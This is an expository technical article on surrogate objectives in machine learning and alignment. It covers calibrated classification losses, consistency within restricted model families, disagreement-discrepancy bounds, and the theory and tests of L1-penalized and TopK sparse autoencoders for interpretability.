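# Tractable surrogate objectives in AI alignment and the conditions that justify them

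## What is a surrogate objective, and what has to be true for one to work?

A surrogate objective is a quantity that a learning algorithm optimizes in place of the target objective, the quantity its designer cares about. Designers use surrogates because most targets are hard to optimize directly. Some targets change in jumps, so a small adjustment to a model doesn't show which direction to adjust it next. Other targets have no known formula. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have long used surrogates. In the best cases, a justifying theorem proves that optimizing the surrogate also optimizes the target under stated conditions.

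AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and much of it relies on surrogates. Researchers add an L1 penalty (a sum of absolute values) to find the features a neural network uses, because searching for the explanation with the fewest features would take too long. They fit a small classifier to a network's internal numbers to find out what it represents. They fit the Bradley-Terry model, a simple formula for pairwise choices, to capture what people prefer, and they penalize the KL divergence, a measure of difference, to keep a system close to behaviour they trust. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats the whole alignment problem as a gap between what a designer wants and the proxy that training optimizes. Its first example, which also has the best-developed theory, is a classifier whose designer cares about errors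 but trains it on a more convenient loss.

### Logistic loss in place of a count of errors

Suppose a program must sort emails into spam (label +1) and everything else (label −1). The model computes a score f(x) for each email x and predicts spam when the score is positive. The target objective is the error rate. Minimizing it directly is computationally intractable for many families of functions. Its slope can't be used to improve the model either, because moving the score of a misclassified email from −3 to −2.9 doesn't change the number of errors.

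Logistic loss replaces the count of errors with a smooth curve, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the label times the score and is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is 0.69 at m = 0, falls towards zero as the margin grows, and rises almost linearly as the margin becomes more negative. The curve is convex (it bends only upwards), so an algorithm that keeps reducing the loss cannot get stuck at a local minimum higher than the global one.

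For each input, the score that minimizes the expected value of this loss also minimizes the chance of an error. Take a kind of email that is spam 70 percent of the time. The expected loss of a score s is 0.7 log(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.3 log(1 + e^s), which is lowest at s = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Because that score is positive, the model predicts spam, which is the best available guess. The same calculation works for any probability other than one half. Statisticians call a loss classification-calibrated, or calibrated for short, if a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score at every input.

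Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) showed in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that a convex loss of the margin m is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. The logistic loss meets this condition, as do the exponential loss e^(−m), used in boosting, and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), used in support vector machines. A loss equal to e^(−2m) for negative margins and e^(−m) for positive ones does not, because it has a kink at zero, even though it is convex and decreases everywhere. Under this loss, the best score is exactly 0 both for an input with a 40 percent chance of label +1 and for one with a 60 percent chance, so the sign of the score doesn't show which label is more likely. A loss can also be calibrated without being convex, and the same paper gives an S-shaped example. Convexity helps an algorithm reach the optimal score, whose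 sign is sure to match the more likely label only if the loss is calibrated.

The guarantee follows if f may be any function at all. Each input can then have its own score, so minimizing the average loss means minimizing it separately at every input, and the resulting classifier makes as few errors as any classifier could. A loss with this guarantee is called consistent. Bartlett and colleagues also put numbers on near misses, in the form

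ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

where "excess" means the distance above the lowest possible value and ψ is a function that depends on the loss. For hinge loss ψ(t) = t, so a model within 0.01 of the lowest hinge loss is within one percentage point of the lowest error rate. Logistic loss gives a weaker guarantee. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, reviews a bound under which the excess error rate is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, with logarithms in base 2. An excess of 0.01 then allows up to 14 percentage points of extra error. The bound improves to a linear one when the labels are never close to a coin toss.

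### What a restricted family of functions does

No real model can represent every function, and the guarantee can fail even in a very small example. Suppose the model is f(x) = wx, where w is the only parameter, and the data are three points at x = 1, x = 1 and x = −10, all labeled +1. Any positive w gets the two points at 1 right and the point at −10 wrong, which makes one error. Any negative w makes two errors, so the best w is positive.

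The total logistic loss is 2 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^(10w)). Its slope at w = 0 is +4, because the two near points together contribute −1 and the far point contributes +5. Since the loss is convex, this positive slope means that its minimum is at a negative w, about −0.21, where the model misclassifies both near points. The optimizer found the correct minimum, and more data of the same kind would not help. Logistic loss grows with the size of a mistake, and with only one parameter to adjust, the model can shrink the one large mistake only by making two small ones. Hinge loss has its minimum at w = −0.1, so it also leads to two errors.

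Adding an intercept, so that f(x) = wx + b, fixes the problem. With w = 0 and a large b, every point gets a high positive score and the loss approaches zero. Once the total loss falls below 0.69, no errors can remain, because each error adds at least that much.

In *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) study restrictions that come from outside statistics, such as a demand that a decision rule be fair or easy to explain. They first consider families that limit only which groups of inputs may receive a positive prediction and leave the scores otherwise free. For these families, they prove that minimizing a calibrated loss reliably reaches the lowest possible error rate if and only if some rule in the family achieves it. When no rule does, hinge loss is the only common loss that still finds the best rule in the family.

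Their example has three inputs, 0, 1 and 2, and the best unrestricted classifier predicts +1 at 0 and 2 but −1 at 1. Under the restriction, predictions may not drop from +1 to −1 as the input rises. The best permitted rule predicts +1 only at 2. Minimizing hinge loss finds this rule, but minimizing exponential loss leads to +1 everywhere. Even hinge loss loses its advantage once the scores must also lie on a straight line, as in the three-point example.

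### Consistency within a given family

These failures led to a second notion of consistency, relative to a family H: a loss is H-consistent if coming close to its minimum within H brings the error rate close to the best in H. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, showed that the two notions can rank losses in opposite orders. They generated data with ten classes from a linear rule, so that a perfect linear classifier existed, and fitted linear classifiers to 10,000 examples. Average accuracy was 87.5 percent with a logistic-type loss that is consistent over all functions, and 94.4 percent with a loss that is not. The logistic-type loss keeps lowering the score of every wrong class, while the other loss only compares the right class with the highest-scoring wrong class. In a separate construction where some linear classifier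 makes no errors, they proved that the minimizer of the logistic-type loss errs at least a fifth of the time.

The point-by-point argument fails when the function cannot vary its outputs freely. *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses* (2019) explains that the total loss then no longer splits into a separate problem for each input. Whether the surrogate works depends on the loss, the function family and the target together. In the same paper, the usual cross-entropy loss finds a perfect linear classifier, if one exists, when the target is to get the top guess right, but it can miss one when the target is to have the right label among the top two. Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, found that some losses fail over a naively chosen family of scoring functions but succeed over a more carefully chosen one.

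Zhong replaces these yes-or-no results with bounds for specific families, linear models and networks with one hidden layer. The bounds contain an extra term, the minimizability gap, which is the difference between the best average loss that a single member of the family can reach and the average loss from choosing the best member separately for each input. In the three-point example the gap is about 0.57 per point, because for each point some w fits it as closely as one likes, but no single w fits all three. A gap that large makes the bound too loose to rule out the bad outcome. Users can't correct for the gap either, because it depends on both the family and the unknown distribution and, according to Zhong, one cannot hope to estimate it.

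The adversarial error rate, which counts a prediction as wrong if any tiny change to the input can flip it, is a harder target. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) proved in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that no continuous surrogate is consistent for it without assumptions about the data. Their proof refuted a conference paper from the year before, which had inferred consistency from calibration. Little is known about whether surrogates are consistent for deep networks. Zhong expects the proof techniques to extend to more layers, but as of late 2025 nobody had successfully analysed the networks in modern use, according to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025).

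### The four conditions

Justifying theorems for surrogates differ in their mathematics, but their assumptions fall under four headings.

The *data condition* requires the data to come from the kind of process the theorem assumes. The calibration theorem holds for any relation between inputs and labels, but other theorems require much stronger assumptions, for instance that human choices follow one particular formula.

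The *class condition*, also called realizability, requires that the family of models contain the right answer. The three-point example violates it. Containing a perfect classifier may not be enough. The linear family in Long and Servedio's experiment contained one, but it lacked the scores at which the logistic-type loss reaches its unrestricted optimum. A model is *misspecified* when the data condition or the class condition fails.

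The *optimization condition* requires that training reach the optimum the theorem describes. Coming close is often enough because of bounds like the one above, but Kitagawa and colleagues give an exception. They take two equally likely inputs, the first always labeled +1 and the second always labeled −1, and require the second input's score to be at least as high as the first's. Every permitted rule errs at least half the time. Equal scores between −1 and 1 attain the lowest possible hinge loss, 1, and err exactly half the time. Scores of −0.01 and +0.01 have a hinge loss of 1.01 but misclassify both inputs.

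The *transfer condition* requires that the result be used on the same distribution of inputs it was fitted on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and then miss a cow standing on sand.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses a related division, splitting a trained model's shortfall into approximation error (the family is too small), estimation error (the data are finite) and optimization error (training stops short). It adds errors in the objective itself and failures on unfamiliar inputs. Since none of the three errors is ever exactly zero, the paper concludes that a trained model almost surely does not satisfy its objective, and it argues for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. The premise is right, but it does not by itself justify a limit, because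 a nonzero error in the surrogate can be harmless. The calibration bound, for example, describes a case where a small error in the surrogate guarantees a small error in the target. The paper's stronger argument is that nobody can say in advance at what point further optimization of an imperfect objective starts to do damage.

### Networks, policies and where the surrogates are convex

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines its input with a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A layer's activations are the vector of numbers it computes for a given input. A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and therefore to every possible answer to a question. The policy, written π, is the model being trained, viewed as a distribution over answers. The reference policy,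 π_ref, is the earlier model that researchers compare it with. A reward model is another network that learns from human judgements to give each answer a score.

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, for a question x, is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all answers y. It is zero when the two distributions agree. If the reference policy gives two answers a probability of one half each and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. With the roles exchanged it is 0.51, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It becomes infinite if the policy ever produces an answer that the reference policy would never give.

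Each of these surrogates is convex, but in a different variable. An L1 penalty is convex in the code, which lists how strongly each direction in a set (the dictionary) contributes to rebuilding an activation vector. The full fitting problem is convex in the code only while the dictionary stays fixed. Logistic loss is convex in the scores. The KL divergence is convex in the policy's probabilities, and expected reward is linear in them, so reward minus a KL penalty has a single best policy.

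In a deep network, though, none of the surrogates is convex in the weights that training adjusts. A simple example is f(x) = w₂w₁x, a model with two layers of one weight each. The weights (3, 3) and (−3, −3) both give the function 9x, whose logistic loss on a point at x = 1 with label +1 is about 0.0001. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 0.69, but a convex function can never be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. Training a dictionary and a code together causes the same problem, because the model multiplies them. Without convexity, we lose its guarantee that training can reach the optimum, but large networks often reach very low training loss anyway.

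The exception is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on a frozen network's activations to predict some property of the input or output. Bartlett and colleagues point out that when a model's scores are linear in its weights, as a probe's are, a convex loss is convex in the weights too. A probe therefore meets the optimization condition almost automatically, and any doubt concerns the other three conditions. The theory was built for models like this one, and in 2006 Bartlett and colleagues reported that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks.

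### Disagreement discrepancy

A surrogate can also fail when the family is unrestricted and training is perfect, and people may use it for some time before anyone checks. A recent case comes from the study of distribution shift, the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In 2023 Rosenfeld and Garg published a way to bound a model's error on new data without labels for that data. The method trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on the old data and disagree with it on the new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the new data minus the rate on the old. If even the best critic achieves only a small discrepancy, the first model's error probably has not grown much. The bound is sound only if training finds the best critic, because underestimating the discrepancy gives a bound that looks tight but may be false.

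The method needs a surrogate because disagreement rates are calculated from counts. Rosenfeld and Garg used cross-entropy to reward agreement on the old data and a smooth convex loss to reward disagreement on the new data. Ginsberg and colleagues used a different disagreement loss in a test for harmful shifts. Marchant and colleagues proved that neither combination is consistent when there are more than two classes, even with infinite data and a critic that can be any function.

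If there are three classes and an input is 0.8 times as common in the old data as in the new, the critic gains by disagreeing with the first model on that input. But the loss of Ginsberg and colleagues is lowest when the critic spreads its disagreement evenly over the other classes, so the best critic gives the first model's class a probability of 0.44 and each of the others 0.28. The critic predicts the most probable class, so it agrees with the first model. With ten classes, this mismatch occurs for every input that is between 1/9 and 1 times as common in the old data as in the new. For the loss of Rosenfeld and Garg, the range starts at 5/9. With two classes, the range is empty and both surrogates are consistent.

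Marchant and colleagues instead propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the first model's class. They state that this loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the three-class example counts against this. The new loss depends only on p, and its optimum is again p = 0.44, however the critic divides the remaining 0.56. Dividing it into 0.50 and 0.06 gives the right prediction, but an even division has the same loss and gives the wrong one. The new loss still permits the error that the older loss forces, so a consistency theorem would need a further condition on how the critic divides the rest.

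The new loss performs better in practice. Across 130 combinations of shift and model from 11 image datasets, it gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80 percent of cases. On heart-disease records with five grades of severity, it improved the detection of harmful shifts from only ten samples, raising the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) from 0.82 to 0.91. But when Marchant and colleagues set a small permitted failure rate for the error bounds in the image tests, the bounds from both losses failed more often than that. The critics in those tests were single linear layers on top of a frozen network, which the consistency theory for unrestricted functions does not cover.

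## Does an L1 penalty recover the features a network uses?

The L1 penalty has one of the strongest theoretical justifications of any surrogate objective, but the theorem behind it covers an easier problem than the one interpretability researchers face. The theorem comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. It assumes we know exactly how each measurement combines the numbers. Interpretability researchers apply the same penalty to activations without knowing how the network combines its features.

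### Compressed sensing

Suppose one of N coins has the wrong weight. *Compressed Sensing* (2010) points out that two measurements are enough to find it, whereas repeatedly weighing half the coins against the other half takes about log N weighings. If the coins are numbered, the first measurement can be their total deviation from the correct weight, and the second can be the same total with each coin's deviation multiplied by its number. If the results are 0.3 and 2.1 grams, the wrong coin is number 2.1/0.3 = 7, and it is 0.3 grams too heavy.

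The general problem is to find z from n measurements y = Az, where A is a known matrix and z is a list of m numbers, at most k of them nonzero. If the entries of A are random, k + 1 measurements almost always determine z, according to *Deterministic Bounds for Restricted Isometry of Compressed Sensing Matrices* (2011), but finding z means searching every set of k positions. With 40 nonzero numbers among 4,096, there are more than 10^96 such sets.

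The convex surrogate replaces the count of nonzero numbers, known as the L0 norm, with the L1 norm |z₁| + … + |zₘ|. Finding the list with the smallest L1 norm that fits the measurements takes time that grows only with the cube of the problem's size. It needs about C k log(m/k) measurements, where C is a constant and k log(m/k) is 185 in this example. *Do log factors matter?* (2019) explains that any method with a comparable error guarantee needs at least this many, up to the constant.

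A small example shows why minimizing the L1 norm produces zeros and how it can give the wrong answer. If the only measurement is z₁ + 2z₂ = 2, the solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), but the solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 1). If the true values were (2, 0), this solution is sparse but wrong. Because z₂ counts double in the measurement, (0, 1) satisfies the equation with half the L1 norm of (2, 0).

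The restricted isometry property rules out such cases. A matrix has this property if multiplying by it barely changes the length of any sparse list:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every z with at most s nonzero entries.

This means that the columns in any small group are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each has a length near 1. The theorem uses s = 2k because two lists with k nonzero entries can differ in 2k places. If they gave the same measurements, A would shrink their difference to zero, which the property rules out. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves a version in which L1 minimization exactly recovers every list with k nonzero entries if δ is below 1/3. *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009) recounts that recovery fails for some matrices once δ reaches 1/√2, or about 0.71.

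*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that small measurement noise, or a list that is approximately sparse, leads to only small errors in the answer. Random matrices have the property with high probability if n is large enough. But checking whether a particular matrix has it is NP-complete, according to *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008), so we usually can't check large matrices.

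### What a sparse autoencoder changes

Researchers apply this theory to networks because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved for a simple model that this arrangement works better than giving each feature its own perpendicular direction if features are rare enough. On this view, an activation vector x corresponds to the measurements, the feature directions are the columns of A, and the strengths of the active features are the unknown list z.

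A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find both the directions and the strengths. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation vector as x̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ, where the learned directions dᵢ form the dictionary. Each direction together with its activation zᵢ is a latent, and there are usually many more latents than dimensions. Training minimizes the average of

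‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes the L1 penalty as a budget, in which activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

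The compressed-sensing theorem does not cover this procedure, mainly because the dictionary is unknown and must be learned. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the learned dictionary is the right one. An SAE with two latents per dimension, one pointing each way along the axis, can reconstruct every activation vector exactly, whatever features the network uses. Anything the method reveals about those features therefore depends on the L1 penalty.

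The joint problem isn't convex either, as the previous section explained. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can get stuck, using an example with two features and two latents, where only the strongest latent may be active. One latent responds to both features and points halfway between them, while the other never activates. The reconstruction error is 1, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce it, although a perfect solution exists. This helps explain why developers restart "dead" latents during training.

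A compressed-sensing solver also runs a separate optimization for each input, while an SAE encodes every input with one linear layer and a threshold. An example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the SAE can do worse. Three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An encoder whose weights are the true directions outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. No method could recover all three strengths, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. But an L1 solver that allows only positive strengths would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which reconstructs the input exactly.

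The theorem guarantees recovery of every sparse list, regardless of how often two features occur together. But an SAE learns its dictionary from the data, so co-occurrence helps determine which dictionary has the lowest loss. An SAE also doesn't have to fit the activations exactly, so a worse reconstruction can have a lower total loss if it reduces the penalty enough.

### Shrinkage

That trade-off makes every active feature look weaker than it is. Take one feature of strength x and a latent that points in exactly the right direction. The loss is (x − z)² + λ|z|. For positive z its slope is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at

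z = x − λ/2.

If a feature's strength x is below λ/2, its best activation z is 0. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.8, one of strength 0.3 gets 0.1, and one of strength 0.15 gets 0, so weaker features lose a larger share of their strength.

If all feature directions were perpendicular, we could add λ/2 back to each active feature's activation. But when two active directions overlap with a cosine of 0.5, each activation falls short by λ/3, so the right correction depends on which other features are active.

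Cui and colleagues also use "shrinking" for an effect that occurs without a penalty. For example, suppose two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, so the network's activation vector contains only the difference, 0.2. The encoder outputs 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and an unrelated feature of strength 0.5 appears to be the strongest. Changing the autoencoder would not help, because many other pairs of strengths leave the same difference. In this case, the network's geometry violates the restricted isometry property.

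### Absorption and hedging

Suppose a child feature occurs only when its parent does, as "labrador" occurs only with "dog". Let their directions p and c be perpendicular, with length 1, and let both features have strength 1. Separate latents for p and c reconstruct the vector p + c with a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing along (p + c)/√2 reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single latent has a lower L1 penalty. The dictionary with the lowest loss therefore has one latent for "dog without labrador" and one for "dog and labrador together".

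Chanin and colleagues reported a case in 2024 in which a latent for words starting with S failed to activate on "short", which had a latent of its own. Researchers call this absorption. Anyone relying on the first latent to detect words starting with S would have missed "short".

The L0 penalty, which counts active latents, is also lower for the merged latent, because it replaces two active latents with one. The convex relaxation therefore isn't the cause. L1 is a surrogate for L0, which is itself a surrogate for the features the network uses. For a known dictionary, compressed sensing gives conditions, such as the restricted isometry property, under which minimizing L1 and minimizing L0 give the same solution. A dictionary with that property can't contain p, c and the merged direction together, because p + c minus √2 times the merged direction is zero. But an SAE learns its dictionary, so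 training can create the merged direction whenever doing so lowers the loss.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) generalizes the example. For the L1 objective with an ideal encoder, a parent and child feature are unstable unless their directions coincide, so an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that activates only while another is active. Independent sparse features are stable, and so are mutually exclusive categories, provided that at least half the inputs contain none of them. Absorption turns a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. So does feature splitting, a related effect that replaces a broad latent such as "mathematics" with several narrow ones such as "geometry" and "topology".

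Wider dictionaries split features further. Reconstructing a vector exactly takes a total activation at least equal to the vector's length, and a single latent pointing in the vector's direction reaches that minimum. With unlimited latents, the L1 objective is therefore lowest when every direction that occurs in the data has its own latent.

Dorrell tested the theory on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. On the kind of web text used in training, none of the about 14 million ordered pairs of its 3,700 active latents violated the conditions. Because the method would remove parent-child pairs anyway, their absence from a trained SAE is poor evidence that the network lacks hierarchies. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that responded to islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation in code, and only when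 a more general indentation latent was active. This is a failure of the transfer condition, and Dorrell suggests looking for such violations as a quick way to detect that a dictionary no longer fits its data. The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so passing the check doesn't show that the features are right.

Having too few latents causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies an autoencoder too narrow to give each of two features its own latent. The second feature is present 20 percent of the time when the first is present and 10 percent of the time otherwise. A latent for the first feature can reduce the average reconstruction error by including a little of the second. This mixing, called hedging, occurred with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1, so a stronger penalty prevented the error in this case. Giving each feature its own latent also prevented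 it, but extra latents leave more room for absorption and splitting, which makes it hard for developers to choose a width.

### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders

In 2024 several groups introduced or scaled up designs that avoid shrinkage. The gated SAE uses one calculation to detect which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly. JumpReLU leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, and its training penalizes the number of active latents. TopK, which dates from 2013, keeps the k largest activations for each input and drops the penalty. BatchTopK makes the same selection across a batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU and TopK don't penalize the size of an activation, which removes the pressure to shrink it below its true value.

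These designs bring back some of the difficulties that L1 was meant to avoid. The number of active latents changes in jumps, so JumpReLU needs a smoothed approximation of its slope, and developers must choose how much smoothing to use. TopK is sensitive to the random seed. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated training runs on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that TopK latents matched worst from run to run. L1 latents matched better, and in three of four comparisons they also matched better than latents from the method the paper proposes. This consistency is an argument for L1, even though L1 gives a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

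None of these changes removes the incentive for absorption, because a merged latent still counts as one active latent where separate latents count as two. TopK also requires choosing the number of active latents, and the right number for a language model is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested the effect of this number on artificial data with 50 correlated features. When the SAE's average number of active latents matched the true number of active features, it learned the features exactly. With too few active latents, latents picked up pieces of correlated features, and the latents for common features were affected most. With too many, the SAE found degenerate solutions that also mixed features. In a smaller example, lowering the average from the correct value of 2 to 1.8 caused mixing. A sparser SAE can therefore have the wrong directions even if it looks easier to interpret.

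### Recovery theorems for networks

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 are meant to replace the compressed-sensing guarantee with one that fits neural networks. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when the activations of a network layer contain sparse features in a recoverable form. They consider a classification task in which the true label probabilities depend on underlying variables through a linear map followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. At the optimum, if the layer has at least as many dimensions as the map, the part of the activations that affects the network's output is a linear function of the variables. If the map also keeps all sparse combinations of variables distinct, the activations do too.

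In a narrower layer, the optimum is generally nonlinear, and a sum of fixed directions is then the wrong model. In an experiment with eight relevant dimensions, a nonlinear encoder did better than a linear one at widths below eight, and both fitted almost perfectly at widths of eight or more.

The last layer of a language model roughly has the form this theorem needs, because a linear map and a softmax turn its activations into next-word probabilities. But that layer may be too narrow, and the theorem doesn't cover the middle layers. Keeping sparse combinations distinct also guarantees only that the sparsest solution is unique, not that L1 minimization, let alone an SAE, will find it.

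Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions minimize an autoencoder's reconstruction error in the limit where features are so rare that practically no input contains two, provided that no two directions form an acute angle. They also state that this solution is unique if there are as many latents as features, but it is not unique when four features point along the two axes of a plane and in the opposite directions. Four latents rotated by 45 degrees from these features also rebuild every vector with zero error, and none of them matches a feature. Tang and colleagues found a similar solution in a synthetic test with four features. The uniqueness theorem leaves out the L1 penalty, which would favor the true latents in this case, because rebuilding one feature of strength 1 takes a total activation of 1 with the true latents and 1.41 with the rotated ones.

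The assumption that only one feature is active at a time is implausible for language. Cui and colleagues allow 32 active latents per input in their tests on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The analysis by Tang and colleagues relies on an approximation that similarly requires an average of at most one active feature. Cui and colleagues conclude that full recovery is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity, but their argument concerns a one-layer encoder that shares its weights with the decoder and has no bias terms. To improve recovery, they give more weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that seem to mix fewer features. On Pythia-160M, this improved how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a written description, raising the score by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

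Chen and colleagues allow several features to be active at once. Under their conditions, the feature directions are essentially unique, except that features can be reordered, rescaled or split into parts. Each input may contain only a small, fixed number of features, each feature must be reasonably strong on average when present, and the directions must be nearly perpendicular. For any two features, the fraction of inputs containing one that also contain the other must be far below 1/√m, where m is the number of features.

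Nearly perpendicular directions are plausible in a layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a small number of active features may be too, but the limit on co-occurrence is implausible. With 10,000 features, the limit is 1 percent, yet a "dog" feature is active every time a "labrador" feature is. Even a feature unrelated to all the others breaks the limit if it is active on more than 1 percent of words, as features for common grammar presumably are. The theorem thus excludes the hierarchies that cause absorption. In the paper's simulations, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

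A second theorem by Chen and colleagues covers training, but without an L1 penalty. Their algorithm adjusts each latent's bias to control how often the latent activates. They prove that, in a simplified version of the algorithm, each feature ends up with at least one latent pointing along it if the feature directions are random, the features are about equally common, the bias lies in a certain range and the dictionary is wide enough. The required width is roughly m(1/p)^(1/h²), where m is the number of features, p is how often a latent activates and h measures how strong a feature typically is. With three equally strong features per input, h² is 1/3, so if p = 0.01 the dictionary needs about a million latents per feature.

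The simulations succeeded with about three latents per feature. The proof treats latents as learning independently, but in real training, once one latent captures a feature, that feature no longer contributes to the reconstruction error, so other latents learn something else. Recovery can still succeed when the number of latents falls short of the proof's requirement by a factor of hundreds of thousands, but not when the co-occurrence limit is exceeded by that much.

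In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask whether two SAEs trained on the same data will agree, rather than whether they find the true features. They prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still disagree, because some dictionaries allow equally accurate encoders to activate different latents on the same input. They also relax the restricted isometry property so that it has to hold only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. Two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations if this relaxed property holds, the latents occur in varied enough combinations, and the reconstruction error is small on almost every input. Researchers can estimate the relaxed property for a trained SAE.

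The experiments use activation vectors with 768 dimensions, 4,096 latents and 40 active latents per input. The 768 dimensions are about four times the 185 measurements calculated earlier, but the constants matter. The classical theorem requires δ below 1/3 for groups of 80 directions. In 768 dimensions, 80 random directions can stretch a squared length by a factor of about (1 + √(80/768))², or 1.75, so δ is at least about 0.75. The worst-case guarantee therefore does not hold at this size, even for random matrices, which suit it best.

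Recovery can still work. On synthetic data built from random directions, Nelson and colleagues got a 99.7 percent overlap in active latents between runs, compared with 11 percent for the usual TopK design. This required allowing negative activations, so that the dictionary no longer needed pairs of opposite directions, and having the encoder refine its output in five steps. With negative activations but a one-step encoder, the overlap was 49 percent, so the simple encoder was the main obstacle on these data.

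On Pythia-160M, by contrast, the overlap was 40 percent for TopK, 63 percent once negative activations were allowed, and only 38 percent with the five-step encoder, which had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimization difficulties. The data condition may also fail. The lowest reconstruction error on Pythia was 0.148, compared with 0.001 on the synthetic data, so the activations may not be sums of 40 directions from any dictionary of this size.

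Better agreement between training runs would not prove that the network uses the features they find. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a bare minimum, and a dictionary shaped by absorption can meet all the conditions of their theorem. The theorem rules out latents that always occur together, but absorption produces latents that are active on different inputs. Two training runs could agree almost perfectly on "dog without labrador" and "dog and labrador together", even if the network represents "dog" and "labrador" separately.

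## What do tests of sparse autoencoders show?

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the right answer. They have instead tested SAEs indirectly, by training them on artificial data whose features they chose and by comparing them with versions that have random parts, with SAEs from other training runs, and with simpler methods on practical tasks. Most of the results are bad for SAEs, to varying degrees, and a theory from October 2026 explains part of the pattern.

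### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built artificial activation vectors by adding about 20 of them at a time, with varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on these vectors: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the way the data was built. The features were also independent of each other, so there were no hierarchies to cause absorption.

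When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent of them and BatchTopK found 3. A feature counts as found if some latent's cosine with it is above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also found almost none. Yet these three designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its hard limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. The experiment doesn't show whether the other designs got stuck during training or whether a wrong dictionary scores better on their objectives.

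In a second test, the feature frequencies were more like those in real networks, with a few common features and many rare ones. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK found 43 percent of the features and the others each found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages give a feature that is active on 6 percent of inputs the same weight as one active on three inputs in a million. In this test, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all activations, and the most common 43 percent for about 99 percent. TopK therefore missed little of what a typical vector contained, but an auditor looking for signs of a rare behavior would still have reason to worry about the other 57 percent of features.

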